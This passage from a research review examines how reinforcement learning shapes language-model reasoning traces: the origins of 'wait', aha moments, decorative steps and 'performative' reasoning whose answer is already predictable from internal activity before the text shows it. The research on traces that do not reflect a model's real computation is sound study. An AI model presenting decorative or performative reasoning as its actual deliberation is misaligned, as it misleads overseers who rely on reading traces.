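The fall in the first model came mainly from one error, closing a cell that wasn't on the open list, which occurred in 18% of all responses before GRPO and 40% after. A trace can fail this way because the model left out an earlier line that opened the cell. The model might have been abbreviating a sensible search or writing lines with no connection to the maze, and the checker treats both the same.

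Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that GRPO should make correct traces more common. Let α be the chance of a right answer after a correct trace, β the chance after an incorrect one, and p the share of traces that are correct. With a large group of responses, the average GRPO score of a correct trace is

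(1 − p)(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α is greater than β. For instance, if α = 0.9, β = 0.3 and p = 0.5, correct traces score about +0.61 on average and incorrect ones −0.61. Training would then favour correct traces although nobody checks them.

They also offer evidence from a 32-billion-parameter model, counting a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts had both a right answer and a correct trace. By this measure, the model did better after reinforcement learning than before for every K up to 1,024. Another language model judged the traces, so these judgments are less certain than the maze checker's, though the researchers confirmed by hand that the judge was reliable.

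The Searchformer-style maze model is a counterexample to the general prediction. Its valid traces lead to the right path almost by definition, so α was well above β, yet validity fell. The formula compares averages, but GRPO also rewards every invalid trace that happens to succeed. Because all traces depend on the same weights, a pattern that produces invalid traces but works on some mazes can spread to others where the model used to write a valid search.

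Even when a trace is valid, the answer may not depend on it. To measure this dependence, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, stopped the trace after each token and made the model answer immediately. They then compared the probability of the answer it gave after the full trace with the probability of that same answer at each stopping point. The average difference is close to zero if the model had settled on its answer before it wrote anything.

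Researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured how much its answers depended on the trace by cutting the trace short. Dependence fell during training in 19 of them, and in 18 it ended close to zero. It rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On the tasks where the trace mattered least by the end, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. The trace therefore tended to have little effect when the model didn't need one, which matches the easy arithmetic problems that a model could solve while writing about something else. However, cutting a trace short removes token positions as well as content, so a high dependence score wouldn't prove that the words mattered.

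In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) found a reason to be careful with all experiments on corrupted training data. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics examples, some of which contained realistic mistakes. As the share of faulty examples rose from none to all, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 13.8%, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, then raised accuracy to about 60% whatever the share of faulty examples. Training on eight three-line examples with absurd sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, led to 69.3% accuracy after GRPO, compared with 35.0% for GRPO alone.

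In their interpretation, fine-tuning taught the model a layout and reinforcement learning taught it to solve the problems. If so, a model can benefit from nonsense examples without later writing nonsense itself. We can't confirm from the accuracy figures that its later traces were sound, and the swapped maze models show that they need not be. But the quality of the training traces is a poor guide to how a model's own traces affect its answers after reinforcement learning.

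### From small models to frontier models

A commercial reasoning model has been trained on billions of sentences in which one statement supports another, so it is more likely to use written steps in their ordinary sense than a maze model with a vocabulary of 944 tokens, which was trained on none. The difference between the small maze model and Qwen3-8B suggests that pretraining matters, although the two experiments also differ in model size, notation and training method. Puduppully and colleagues write of their own small models that "direct extrapolation to frontier systems is unwarranted".

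A larger model's answers could depend either less or more on the content of its trace. A larger model can do more work internally, so it can solve more problems without its trace, and on those problems the trace may not affect the answer. But people also give larger models much harder problems, with long chains of dependent steps, and the arithmetic results suggest that the content of the trace matters most on such problems.

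Editing a trained model's trace, as with changing 147 to 150 in the common divisor example, would settle whether the model uses it. Corrupting the training data can't, because each new model can adapt to the traces it learns from. Mazes with loops would suit this experiment, since some have two equally short routes. Researchers could take a model trained on correct traces, supply a valid trace that leads to one route or the other, and see which path the model gives. Both traces would be valid and in a familiar style, so a change in the answer couldn't be a reaction to errors or strange text. If the path regularly followed the trace, the model would be using the trace's content, but if the path stayed the same, the model would be ignoring that content even though the trace was valid.

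The same design would work for a large open-weight reasoning model on problems where an early choice is arbitrary but affects a checkable final answer. Researchers would also need to vary the number of dependent steps, because the evidence so far suggests that the result will differ between a four-step problem and a twenty-step one.

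## Whether reinforcement learning created the reflective phrases

DeepSeek's preprint described R1-Zero's reflection as arising spontaneously during reinforcement learning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked whether the model already wrote reflective phrases before that training. They tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. They gave it 500 questions from MATH, a collection of school competition problems, in DeepSeek's own template.

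Some of its responses already contained "aha" and "wait". While simplifying a sum of sines, the model writes "Aha! I can use this" and applies an identity. In a problem about Pascal's triangle, it writes "awkward silence" between asterisks, as people do in online chat, and goes on, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

### Counting reflection in base models

To measure how common such passages were, Liu and colleagues collected 40,000 responses from each of several base models. They sampled eight responses per question at each of ten temperatures, which control how random the sampling is. A program searched the responses for 15 words and phrases, including "recheck", "reconsider" and "think again". Separately, the language model GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response showed reflection.

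Each method made mistakes that the other could catch. The program flagged "check again" in a response that only described a procedure for increasing k and testing it. GPT-4o-mini flagged a response that tried 496 and then 492 in an ordinary search for a multiple of both 3 and 4. The researchers therefore combined the two methods and counted a question as reflective if at least one of its eight responses was. By this measure, nearly all the base models gave reflective responses to some questions. V3-Base produced what the paper calls "a decent amount" of reflection, and R1-Zero produced more.

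"Wait" wasn't on the list of 15 because it caused too many false alarms. The evidence that V3-Base wrote "aha" and "wait" therefore consists of selected examples, while the counts cover other phrases. This evidence is enough to refute the idea that reinforcement learning created this way of writing. It doesn't conflict with DeepSeek's count, in which "wait" almost never appeared at first and became common later.

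Reinforcement learning can reinforce a phrase even if the base model uses it very rarely. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million responses during training. A phrase that the base model used in one out of 100,000 responses would have appeared in about 53 of them, even if training had never made it more common. Each time it appeared in a successful response, training would have reinforced it along with the rest of the response.

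### Growth without a jump

Steady training can also make a phrase's use appear to rise suddenly. Suppose that a phrase starts out in one response in 1,000, and that training doubles its odds every 500 steps. It would appear in about 3% of responses after 2,500 steps and about 51% after 5,000. A chart of its use would look almost flat for the first half of that time. So even if longer responses don't explain the late spike in R1-Zero's use of "wait", the spike doesn't mean that the model discovered something at that point.

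In a smaller experiment, *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about an island where some people always lie and the rest always tell the truth. Words such as "check" and "verify" slowly became more common over the first 1,800 steps, with no jump. The model was already reflecting and verifying by step 10, and it never wrote anything like R1-Zero's "aha moment".

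Xie and colleagues stress that nothing in the puzzles taught the model to reflect. But before it saw the puzzles, the model had learned from an enormous amount of other text, and its developer had fine-tuned it to follow instructions. Their experiment is good evidence about how reflective words spread in one model, but weak evidence about where the words came from.

### Correcting mistakes during pretraining

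Tests of finished base models can't show when an ability developed, so *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested 40 checkpoints (copies saved at different points in pretraining) of the open OLMo-2 models. The researchers gave each checkpoint questions in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge, along with solutions containing deliberate errors that led to wrong answers. They added the word "Wait," to the end of each solution and let the checkpoint continue.

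In 231 of the 240 combinations of six question sets and 40 checkpoints, the model overcame the planted errors and got the right answer at least once. When the researchers instead used the model's own wrong solutions, to questions that every checkpoint of its size had failed, it succeeded at least once in 154 combinations. More pretraining generally helped, with an average correlation of 0.76 between accuracy on the planted errors and the logarithm of the computation used. After the supplied "Wait," one checkpoint from very early in pretraining wrote that 42.6 is not a whole number.

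"At least once" is an easy standard to meet, since one of the question sets had 9,070 items. Essential AI also counts every right answer as reflection, even if the response doesn't mention a mistake. A model might get the right answer by ignoring the faulty solution and starting over. Responses that acknowledge a mistake are better evidence, and they became more common on all six sets with more pretraining.

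The researchers supplied the "Wait," themselves in most of these tests. On one set of arithmetic word problems, they also tried leaving it out, and replacing it with "Wait, I made a mistake". The checkpoints corrected some errors without any prompt, more with "Wait," and most with the explicit admission. Accuracy after "Wait," closely fitted a weighted average:

accuracy = e × B + (1 − e) × A

Here e is the share of responses in which the model acknowledged a mistake, B is the accuracy after the explicit admission, and A is the accuracy with no prompt, counting only right answers that didn't mention a mistake. This suggests that "Wait," helps mainly by making the model more likely to acknowledge the error. A base model can therefore benefit from the word when somebody supplies it, even if it seldom writes it unprompted.

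### Tracing "wait" through training

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) reported how often 120 models wrote "wait", mostly while solving problems from MATH-500, a standard selection of 500 MATH problems. The paper treated a rate below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens as near-absence.

Their main test used zero-RL runs that started from base models without the word "wait". They included a published model only if, in their own tests, it reached at least half the accuracy its developers reported and hit the length limit in fewer than 20% of responses. That left 18 runs from nine Qwen2.5, Mistral and Qwen3 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The median gain in accuracy was 42.9 percentage points, yet "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of the 18 runs.

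In the researchers' own three runs on Qwen2.5-Math models, "however" accounted for almost all the sentence openings that matched their wider list of reflective expressions, so these models hadn't simply switched to "hmm" or "hold on".

The table gives a selection of the results. Accuracy is on MATH-500, and the last two columns give occurrences of "wait" per 1,000 tokens.

| Model and training | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | "Wait" before | "Wait" after |
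|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, zero-RL (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 10.8 | 91.4 | 0 | under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned on R1's outputs | 35.8 | 89.5 | under 0.01 | 3.25 |
| Qwen3-4B, zero-RL (General-Reasoner) | 71.2 | 79.0 | under 0.01 | 0.29 |
| OLMo-3 7B, mid-training | 0.1 | 35.7 | 0.04 | 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B, zero-RL from the finished base | 52.3 | 84.9 | 5.07 | 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B, zero-RL | 65.8 | 76.4 | 4.95 | 6.62 |
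| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, taught "wait", then GRPO | 41.0 | 77.6 | 7.52 | 0 |

Some of the improvement in accuracy comes from the prompts. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-32B scored 10.8% with one project's settings and 50.4% with another's, so the median gain probably overstates what the models learned. The result for "wait" doesn't depend on the exact size of the gain, since even a model that improved from 50.4% to 83.8% didn't start writing the word.

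General-Reasoner's Qwen3-4B is the exception. Its base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and after reinforcement learning it wrote the word about once every 3,400 tokens. Most of these uses opened a sentence in which the model corrected itself, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." In a larger Qwen3 model, the same recipe left the word's rate just below the threshold. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in the smaller model, because Qwen3's pretraining included more reasoning and synthetic text, but they couldn't confirm that this text contained traces.

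### Where the word enters

OLMo-3's developers released checkpoints from every stage of its training, so Kou and colleagues could find when the word became common. It remained rare during the main part of pretraining, at about 0.04 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. It rose to 4.03 per 1,000 during mid-training, a later stage of pretraining on more carefully selected text. The text for that stage included thinking traces. Human annotators judged the word to be reflective in 2 of 27 sampled occurrences from before mid-training and 15 of 27 from after it.

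Fine-tuning on traces had a similar effect. Of 14 models fine-tuned this way from bases that didn't use "wait", 13 started using it. The other, from NVIDIA, often began sentences with "but" or "perhaps" instead. The two Qwen2.5-32B models in the table started from the same base and ended with similar accuracy, but only the one fine-tuned on R1's outputs learned to write "wait".

This evidence supports the view that models usually acquire "wait" from training data. However, R1's own reinforcement learning partly shaped its traces, so a model that imitates them may use the word at a frequency that reinforcement learning produced in R1. A complete history of the word would have to go back to R1-Zero, which isn't among the 18 runs.

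### What reinforcement learning does with it afterwards

Once a model uses "wait", reinforcement learning can raise or lower the word's frequency. Zero-RL raised OLMo-3's rate from about 5 to 12.7 per 1,000 tokens. But when Kou and colleagues trained the same base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the rate fell to 0.81 times its original value. The published run had reached 1.58 times its original value by the same step.

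They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to write "wait", using 512 correct solutions with sentences that opened with the word, and then trained it with GRPO. After GRPO, the word did not appear once in about three million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the length limit and earned no reward, so training might have removed "wait" by favouring shorter responses. The researchers repeated the experiment with a much higher limit, and the word still disappeared.

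Kou and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Most of their comparisons are between models that differ in more than one way, and each published series of checkpoints comes from a single training run. All the reinforcement learning involved English mathematics and models of at most 32 billion parameters. They mention a report that self-verification emerged from zero-RL in a trillion-parameter model, but it doesn't include the base model's rate of "wait".

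The rates also depend on the sampling settings. At a lower temperature, the final OLMo-3 zero-RL model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and 29% of its responses reached the length limit. Some of those responses probably got stuck repeating the word.

### Why reports about Qwen2.5 disagree

Liu and colleagues found frequent signs of reflection in Qwen2.5 base models, whereas Kou and colleagues list Qwen2.5 among the model families that lack "wait". These findings can both be right, because Liu and colleagues left "wait" off their list and Kou and colleagues' main result counts only that word. Qwen2.5 models tend to write "double-check", "re-evaluate" and "check again" instead. DeepSeek's base models never wrote "re-evaluate" in these tests, and Llama models often wrote "think again". Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to pretraining data.

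Even for a single phrase, the unit of counting can change the conclusion. Suppose that 2% of a model's responses contain the phrase once, and that responses average 600 tokens. Among questions with eight responses each, the share with at least one occurrence is

1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.15

so 15% of questions would count as reflective. The rate per 1,000 tokens would be 0.02 / 0.6 ≈ 0.033, which is below the threshold for near-absence.

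Prompts matter too. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 69.0% of MATH-500 questions correctly when given only the question, 50.6% with its developer's usual template and 0.0% with DeepSeek's template. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model's pretraining data included many questions joined directly to their answers. A template that affects accuracy this much could easily change how often the model writes "let me double-check".

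Finally, researchers differ in whether they measure reflection by counting keywords or judging behaviour. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SimpleRL-Zoo* that keywords are only weakly related to reflection and verification. They had GPT-4o label four behaviours in the responses, including verification and backtracking (abandoning an approach that isn't working). By that measure, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models already behaved reflectively and changed little during zero-RL.

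### Behaviours that grow during training

Other base models changed much more. Zeng and colleagues applied zero-RL to ten models, using about 8,000 mathematics problems for each. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% of responses to about 50%, which the researchers describe as the emergence of reflection "from scratch". Verification also grew about three- to fourfold in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B.

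In one example, the trained Mistral model substitutes its first solution back into the original expression. The solution fails, and the model writes "let's try another possibility" and gets the right answer on its second attempt. But when Kou and colleagues tested the same trained model, they found only seven matches for "wait" in 1.5 million tokens, and the few genuine uses all came after the model had given its final answer. A model can therefore start checking its work without adopting "wait", the word people most associate with checking.

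GPT-4o's labels are less certain than a word count. Kou and colleagues compared two other language models with human annotators on 60 sentences from OLMo-3, before and after zero-RL. In the human labels, the share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. In one model's labels it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, while the other model's labels also showed a rise. Kou and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o, and a rise from almost nothing to half of all responses would be hard to explain by labelling mistakes alone.

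It is harder to show that the Mistral model completely lacked the behaviour before training. "Nearly 0%" could include a rare behaviour that training made common, such as a phrase that occurs once in 100,000 responses. Zeng and colleagues have some evidence that training did more than make the model's best existing answers more likely. When they gave the base and trained models the same number of attempts at each problem, up to 128, the share of problems solved was at least 13 percentage points higher for the trained model. The base model might still find some of those solutions in a thousand attempts.

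The starting point matters, however. When the researchers first fine-tuned the Mistral model on about 15,000 short, high-quality solutions, its accuracy rose quickly. But reinforcement learning then produced less verification and backtracking, and lower final accuracy. The examples had apparently taught the model to write direct solutions, so reinforcement learning had fewer attempts at checking to reward.

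### Teaching Llama to backtrack

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues investigated why the same reinforcement learning works well for one model and badly for another. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of problems and Llama about 30%.

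The researchers looked for four behaviours in the models' traces: verifying, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. As Qwen improved, verifying and backtracking also became more common in its traces, but they stayed rare in Llama's.

Because the two models differ in many other ways, Gandhi and colleagues changed Llama's behaviour directly. They fine-tuned it on Countdown examples that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to show chosen behaviours, then repeated the reinforcement learning. With examples that included backtracking, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples that showed the same behaviours but reached only wrong solutions worked equally well. Examples with an empty trace, or one full of placeholder tokens, left Llama at about 30–35%.

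Less specialised training text also worked. The researchers took mathematical web pages rich in the four behaviours, had a language model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on the result. After reinforcement learning, Llama performed about as well as Qwen. The same amount of text with few of these behaviours helped it little.

The experiments are strong evidence that having these behaviours at the start helps a small model learn Countdown. When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened the other two. This indicates that it selected the behaviours that helped in the game from those the model already had.

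The content of the examples may still have mattered, even though training on wrong solutions worked. A failed attempt at Countdown can contain correct sums and good reasons for rejecting a candidate. Gandhi and colleagues quote Qwen writing "8*35 is 280 which is too high", which can be true and useful even if the model doesn't go on to solve the problem. The placeholder examples are evidence against the idea that longer text is enough by itself. But they also trained the model to write the same uninformative text each time, which left reinforcement learning little variation to select from.

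### From origin to function

The evidence from base models shows that reinforcement learning did not create reflection, though it could still turn rare checking into a regular habit. A stronger conclusion would be that the phrases are empty because the model copied them from people. Kambhampati and colleagues come close to this when they suggest that any readable meaning in a trace might be a coincidence.

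The origin of the reflective phrases doesn't rule out real reconsideration, because people learn such phrases from others too. A child who picks up "hang on" from a parent can still use it to mark a genuine second thought.

The comparison is imperfect, since a child presumably has second thoughts before learning what to call them, while a language model learns both the word and its typical surroundings from text. But learning from text can still connect the word to detecting a mistake, because people often write "wait" just after a mistake, and a model that can detect the mistake will be better at predicting the word. During pretraining, the OLMo-2 checkpoints became both better at correcting errors and more likely to acknowledge them openly.

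A model can also learn to write "Wait" from simpler cues, such as the word's usual position in a text. The model that Li and colleagues trained on shuffled steps opened most of its responses with "Wait" or a similar word, before there was anything to reconsider. Knowing that a model learned the word by imitation therefore doesn't show whether it learned to associate the word with mistakes.

Changes in how often a model writes "wait" during reinforcement learning also don't establish what the word does. Training can make a useless word more common if it tends to accompany a useful step, because both get reinforced. Anyone who infers that the word was useful in OLMo-3 and MiMo because it became more common would also have to infer that it was useless in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which stopped using it and became far more accurate.

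The second case shows only that the model didn't need the word. It may still have checked its work in another way, as Qwen did in the Countdown experiment. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "too high" and tried one combination after another until it found one that worked. A count of reflective phrases would have fallen, although the model was still searching for the answer by trial and error.

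## Whether reflective phrases mark a real change in the model

If a model writes "wait" mainly when its calculation has gone wrong, the word should follow mistakes more often than correct steps, and the model's internal activity should look different when the word appears. DeepSeek's researchers made the stronger claim that reflection improves R1-Zero's answers. That claim is easier to start testing, because a program can score the answers.

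### A strict definition of an aha moment

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, trained small models with GRPO and searched more than a million traces for aha moments. They first looked for reasoning shifts. A trace has a shift if it contains wording such as "wait" or "let's try" and also changes its plan, for instance by dropping a hypothesis or switching to another method. A program searched for the wording, and GPT-4o judged whether the plan had changed. On mathematics problems, its judgments agreed well with those of human raters. The researchers counted unclear cases as having no shift, so the true rate may be somewhat higher than the 6.31% of traces they report.

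An aha moment has to meet further conditions. In their definition, checkpoint k of a model has an aha moment on problem q if

1. every earlier checkpoint i nearly always failed: Pᵢ(correct | q) < δ₁
2. every earlier checkpoint i hardly ever shifted: Pᵢ(shift | q) < δ₂
3. attempts with a shift now do better than attempts overall: Pₖ(correct | q, shift) − Pₖ(correct | q) > δ₃

By default all three thresholds are 0.125, and the researchers estimated each probability from eight attempts. Suppose that a model has never solved a problem or shifted on it. At the next checkpoint it gets three of its eight attempts right, and both of the attempts that contain a shift are among the three. The difference in the third condition is then 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, which is well above the threshold. (The researchers also required the difference to pass a statistical test.)

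Their detector flagged only 1.79% of samples, partly because of how an aha moment is defined. One success in eight is 0.125, which isn't below the threshold, so a single lucky success early in training permanently rules out an aha moment on that problem. A single early shift does the same.

These conditions suit the idea that a model suddenly gains an ability during training, but they do not fit the passage that DeepSeek made famous well, because it shows an event within a single trace. Someone can think that R1-Zero had a realisation in that passage and still accept that it had solved or reconsidered such problems before.

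### Accuracy with and without a shift

The looser category of reasoning shifts is more informative. The smallest model worked on cryptic crosswords, MATH-500 problems, and Rush Hour, a puzzle where the player slides vehicles aside to free a car. The table shows results for it and three other models.

| Model | Task | Traces with a shift (%) | Accuracy with a shift (%) | Accuracy without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
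| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Crosswords | 1.2 | 20.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH-500 | 2.6 | 14.4 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rush Hour | 14.3 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 1.5 | 28.2 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 5.0 | 28.2 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | MATH-500 | 2.5 | 33.8 | 65.8 |

The paper also pools the smallest model's results across all three tasks and reports 2.57% accuracy for traces with a shift and 16.44% for traces without one. That comparison is misleading because about five in six of the shifted traces came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved whether it shifted or not.

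In mathematics, shifts clearly go with wrong answers, but hard problems could lead to both more shifts and more failures. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro adjusted for the problem, the smallest model's accuracy gap in mathematics shrank from about 18 percentage points to 8, so more than half of it came from which problems prompted a shift. The apparent benefit in crosswords also shrank, to about 3 points, which could easily be chance.

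Even the remaining 8 points don't show that shifting does harm. Attempts at the same problem can go differently, and one that has run into trouble is more likely to shift. To find out whether a shift helped, researchers would have to compare the result with what the model would have produced from the same point without shifting.

The set-up may also have made shifts less likely, since the mathematics prompt set a limit of 750 tokens, which leaves little room to start again. But not all of the shifts were spontaneous, because the prompts told the models to try again if a check failed. The crossword prompt included a sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider".

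It's unclear how far the results apply to large reasoning models. The paper gives two incompatible shift rates for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, at most 0.25% in the text and about 5% in a table. In the same table, R1 solves only 54% of problems when it doesn't shift, although DeepSeek reported about 97% on this test. The short limit or the strict matching of answers probably lowered this score.

The smallest model's shifted traces did not become reliably more accurate than its other traces at any stage of training, so the researchers ruled out the possibility that shifts are useless early in training and become helpful later.

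### Reflection in R1-Zero

Liu and colleagues ran a fairer test on R1-Zero itself. They took the MATH questions for which at least one of eight responses contained reflection, and sampled 100 responses to each. For each question, they compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection, so differences in difficulty couldn't distort the result.

On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without it. We would expect about that result if reflection had nothing to do with accuracy, since chance would put the reflective responses ahead on some questions and behind on others. The result is also consistent with a small average benefit. R1-Zero doesn't show the large penalty seen in the smaller models' mathematics, perhaps because this test counted any kind of reflection, including a routine check that confirms a correct answer.

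The comparison still isn't an experiment, because researchers didn't control which responses contained reflection. They can do so by preventing the model from writing reflective words. Kou and colleagues cite work in which this barely reduced the accuracy of models trained with reinforcement learning, though the models may have kept checking their work in other words.

### Telling a model to reconsider

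d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tried causing a reconsideration themselves. After a model had answered, they ran it again with the added text "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 8.41 points. It gained only 0.45 points on crosswords and almost nothing on Rush Hour.

The researchers recommend using this prompt when a model is uncertain, which they measure by entropy:

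H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability that token v comes next. Entropy is near zero if the model strongly favours one token, and higher if it spreads the probability over many. The gain was larger in the fifth of responses with the highest average entropy, but the 8.41-point figure is the average over all 320,000 pairs of responses.

A closer look at the pairs shows where the gain came from. The second run corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones. The model had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones, so these numbers represent nearly the same proportion of each, about 23%. If a share p of answers is right at first and 23% of each kind change, the gain is

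0.23 × (1 − p) − 0.23 × p = 0.23 × (1 − 2p)

With p = 0.322, this is about 8 points, as observed. At the same rates, a model that was right 70% of the time would lose about 9 points. The benefit therefore depends on how often the model was wrong initially. The 9-point loss isn't a prediction, because a more accurate model might be better at leaving its right answers alone.

Some answers would also change on any second attempt, since the sampling is random. The comparison is between one run and two, so it can't separate the effect of the word "wait" from the effects of a second attempt and more text. It does show that the model could solve many problems it had just got wrong, and that its own shifts were not a reliable way to reach the correct answers.

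### Whether a step affects the answer

Accuracy can miss the effect of a reflective passage, because the passage can affect an answer without making it right. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of each step directly, using what they call the True-Thinking Score (TTS).

For a step s, let C be the steps before it and y the answer the model gives after the complete trace. The researchers made altered versions, s′ and C′, by adding or subtracting 1, 2 or 3 from the numbers. If a step had no numbers, they deleted it. They then stopped the trace after s, added the words "The final result is", and recorded the probability of y:

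N = P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)

S = P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)

TTS = (|N| + |S|) / 2

N measures whether the model needs the step when everything before it is intact. S measures whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier numbers are wrong.

The step "dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21" from the common divisor example can be altered by changing the 21 to 23. The following probabilities are invented. With the earlier steps intact, the model gives 21 as its answer with probability 0.95 after the original step and 0.75 after the altered one, so N = 0.20. With the earlier steps altered, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.10, so S = 0.40. The score is (0.20 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.30.

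Few real steps score that high. In a seven-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, only 6.4% of steps on AIME problems scored above 0.3. Zhao and colleagues call steps that score 0.005 or less decorative. On the MATH problems, these made up nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% from Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Influential and uninfluential steps were mixed in the same traces.

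Most of the low-scoring steps were ordinary calculations, but some were checks. In one problem, the model has to find the side length of the regular octagon left when the corners are cut off a 10-inch square. It gets 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14 inches, then writes "Wait, but let me compute" and repeats the calculation with more decimal places, which again gives 4.14. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005.

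### Decorative or just redundant

A low N alone shows only that the step was redundant. A person who repeats a sum and gets the same result doesn't change the answer, but nobody would call the second calculation fake. A low S is stronger evidence that the model doesn't rely on its check. To measure S, the researchers corrupt the earlier numbers and leave the check correct, so a model that relied on the check should recover the right answer. In the octagon problem, the check made almost no difference even then.

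A useful step can still score near zero. Changes of 1 to 3 are small, and a capable model may ignore them and solve an easy problem from the question, which leaves the check nothing to correct. The model must also answer right after the step, so a sentence that proposes a new method gets no credit for the work that would have followed. Bogdan and colleagues found the proposal to convert 66666 to decimal very influential when they let the model continue, but it would probably score very low on this test, as would a "wait" whose value lies in the recalculation after it.

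If researchers remove steps one at a time, two steps that back each other up will both look unimportant. Deleting many steps at once helps with this problem. Zhao and colleagues found that Nemotron3-Super-120B largely kept its accuracy after they removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, whereas removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. So the higher-scoring half contained most of what the model needed to state the answer.

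The model may have needed more text to find the answer than to state it. Removing two dead ends from a finished trace can leave the result unchanged, but the model didn't know in advance which method would work. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on 300 of its own shortened traces. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its traces shrank by about a third, from 732 tokens to 488. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but 488 is 67% of 732.) At least some of the text was therefore unnecessary for finding answers as well as for stating them.

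The same group showed that whether a model uses a step can depend on more than the words. They computed the average difference in internal activity between high- and low-scoring steps. Adding this difference to the activity at a step made the model more likely to follow that step. They then collected cases in which a model had ignored its own correct check and answered wrongly because of altered numbers earlier in the trace. With the difference added, the model followed the check and got up to about 51% of these cases right. Since the text of the check was the same both times, a reader can't tell from a well-written check whether the model used it.

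### Predicting the answer before the trace ends

To find out whether a model has settled on an answer, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used three methods on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b:

- **A probe.** They trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity over the trace so far, to predict which of four options the model would eventually choose.
- **A forced answer.** They cut off the trace and made the model choose at once.
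- **A text monitor.** Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and named the answer, but only if the text had already indicated one.

If the probe and the forced answer identify the final choice long before the monitor can, the trace still reads as undecided even though the choice is already predictable. The researchers call such text performative.

They found a lot of it on MMLU, a collection of exam questions that mostly require recalling facts. The probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods instead started near chance and improved gradually.

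The researchers measured how much the probe's rate of improvement over the trace differed from the monitor's. A value near zero means the two improved at nearly the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For gpt-oss, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so even on GPQA's hard questions its text and internal activity matched less closely than R1's.

One MMLU question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe assigned over 90% probability to one option before R1's trace began. R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction did not change. In another trace, about Python code, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, R1 began discussing how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer.

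Even when a probe can predict the answer with high confidence, the model may not have finished deciding. A doctor may be nearly certain of a diagnosis and still order a test that could overturn it. "Performative" suggests a show for an audience, but some of this text may be checking that happened to confirm the first choice. The results do show that on easy questions much of the trace makes little difference to the answer.

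### Reflective turns and the model's confidence

Boppana and colleagues then asked whether reflective turns are performative too. They had Gemini label each paragraph of a trace as a reconsideration, a realisation, a backtrack or none of these. They split R1's 522 MMLU traces into 215 in which the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout, and 307 in which it was lower at some point.

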